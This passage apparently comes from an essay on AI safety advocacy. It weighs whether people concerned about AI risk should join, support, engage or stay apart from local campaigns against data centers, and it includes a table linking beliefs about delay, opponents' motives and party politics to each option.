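But avoiding data center opponents wouldn't protect safety advocates from this problem, since the man accused of attacking Altman's home had written about extinction. Transformer argues that organizing may prevent violence by giving angry people something useful to do. Climate activists have talked about catastrophe for decades without causing many attacks on oil executives. The comparison is encouraging but not conclusive, because AI has a few very famous leaders whom people can blame personally. Any group that organizes protests can at least set rules against threats and enforce them quickly.

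### Which option fits which beliefs?

People who agree about the danger of AI can still disagree about whether to campaign against data centers, depending on what they believe about delay, opponents' motives and party politics.

| Delay | Opponents' motives | Party politics | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local bans will lead to a national pause | Many opponents also want AI to slow down | Voters in both parties will stay opposed to data centers | Join the campaigns |
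| Only a national pause with export limits would matter | They matter little if the votes are there | Some Republicans would support a well-written bill | Support selected measures |
| Local bans do almost nothing | Most opponents care about bills and water but would listen to other concerns | Joining would cost Republican support, but talking would not | Talk without endorsing |
| Bans push chips into other countries | Most opponents object only to the buildings, or think AI is useless | AI safety could easily become a left-wing cause | Keep apart and correct false claims |

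Many people's beliefs will not fit into one row. Someone might think that local bans do nothing to slow AI but that fear of AI brings people to the hearings. That person still has a reason to join the campaigns, which would be a good place to find supporters for AI laws. Someone who values a national pause but thinks most opponents care only about their electricity bills should support the pause and expect to lose allies as soon as Congress deals with electricity prices. It would be wise to get rules for AI models into the pause legislation at the start, while those allies still need the votes.

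Beliefs about party politics matter most to people who want a treaty, because they need 67 senators. Even a small loss of Republican support could outweigh the gains from a year of local victories. People who mainly want AI laws in states that Democrats already control can worry much less about this.

Events in 2027 should change some of these choices. If the new Congress considers a moratorium that would end once data centers pay their own way, people in the second row would have little reason to support it. If a Republican governor or senator campaigns for a pause because of the danger from AI itself, people in the third row could endorse it without giving up much.
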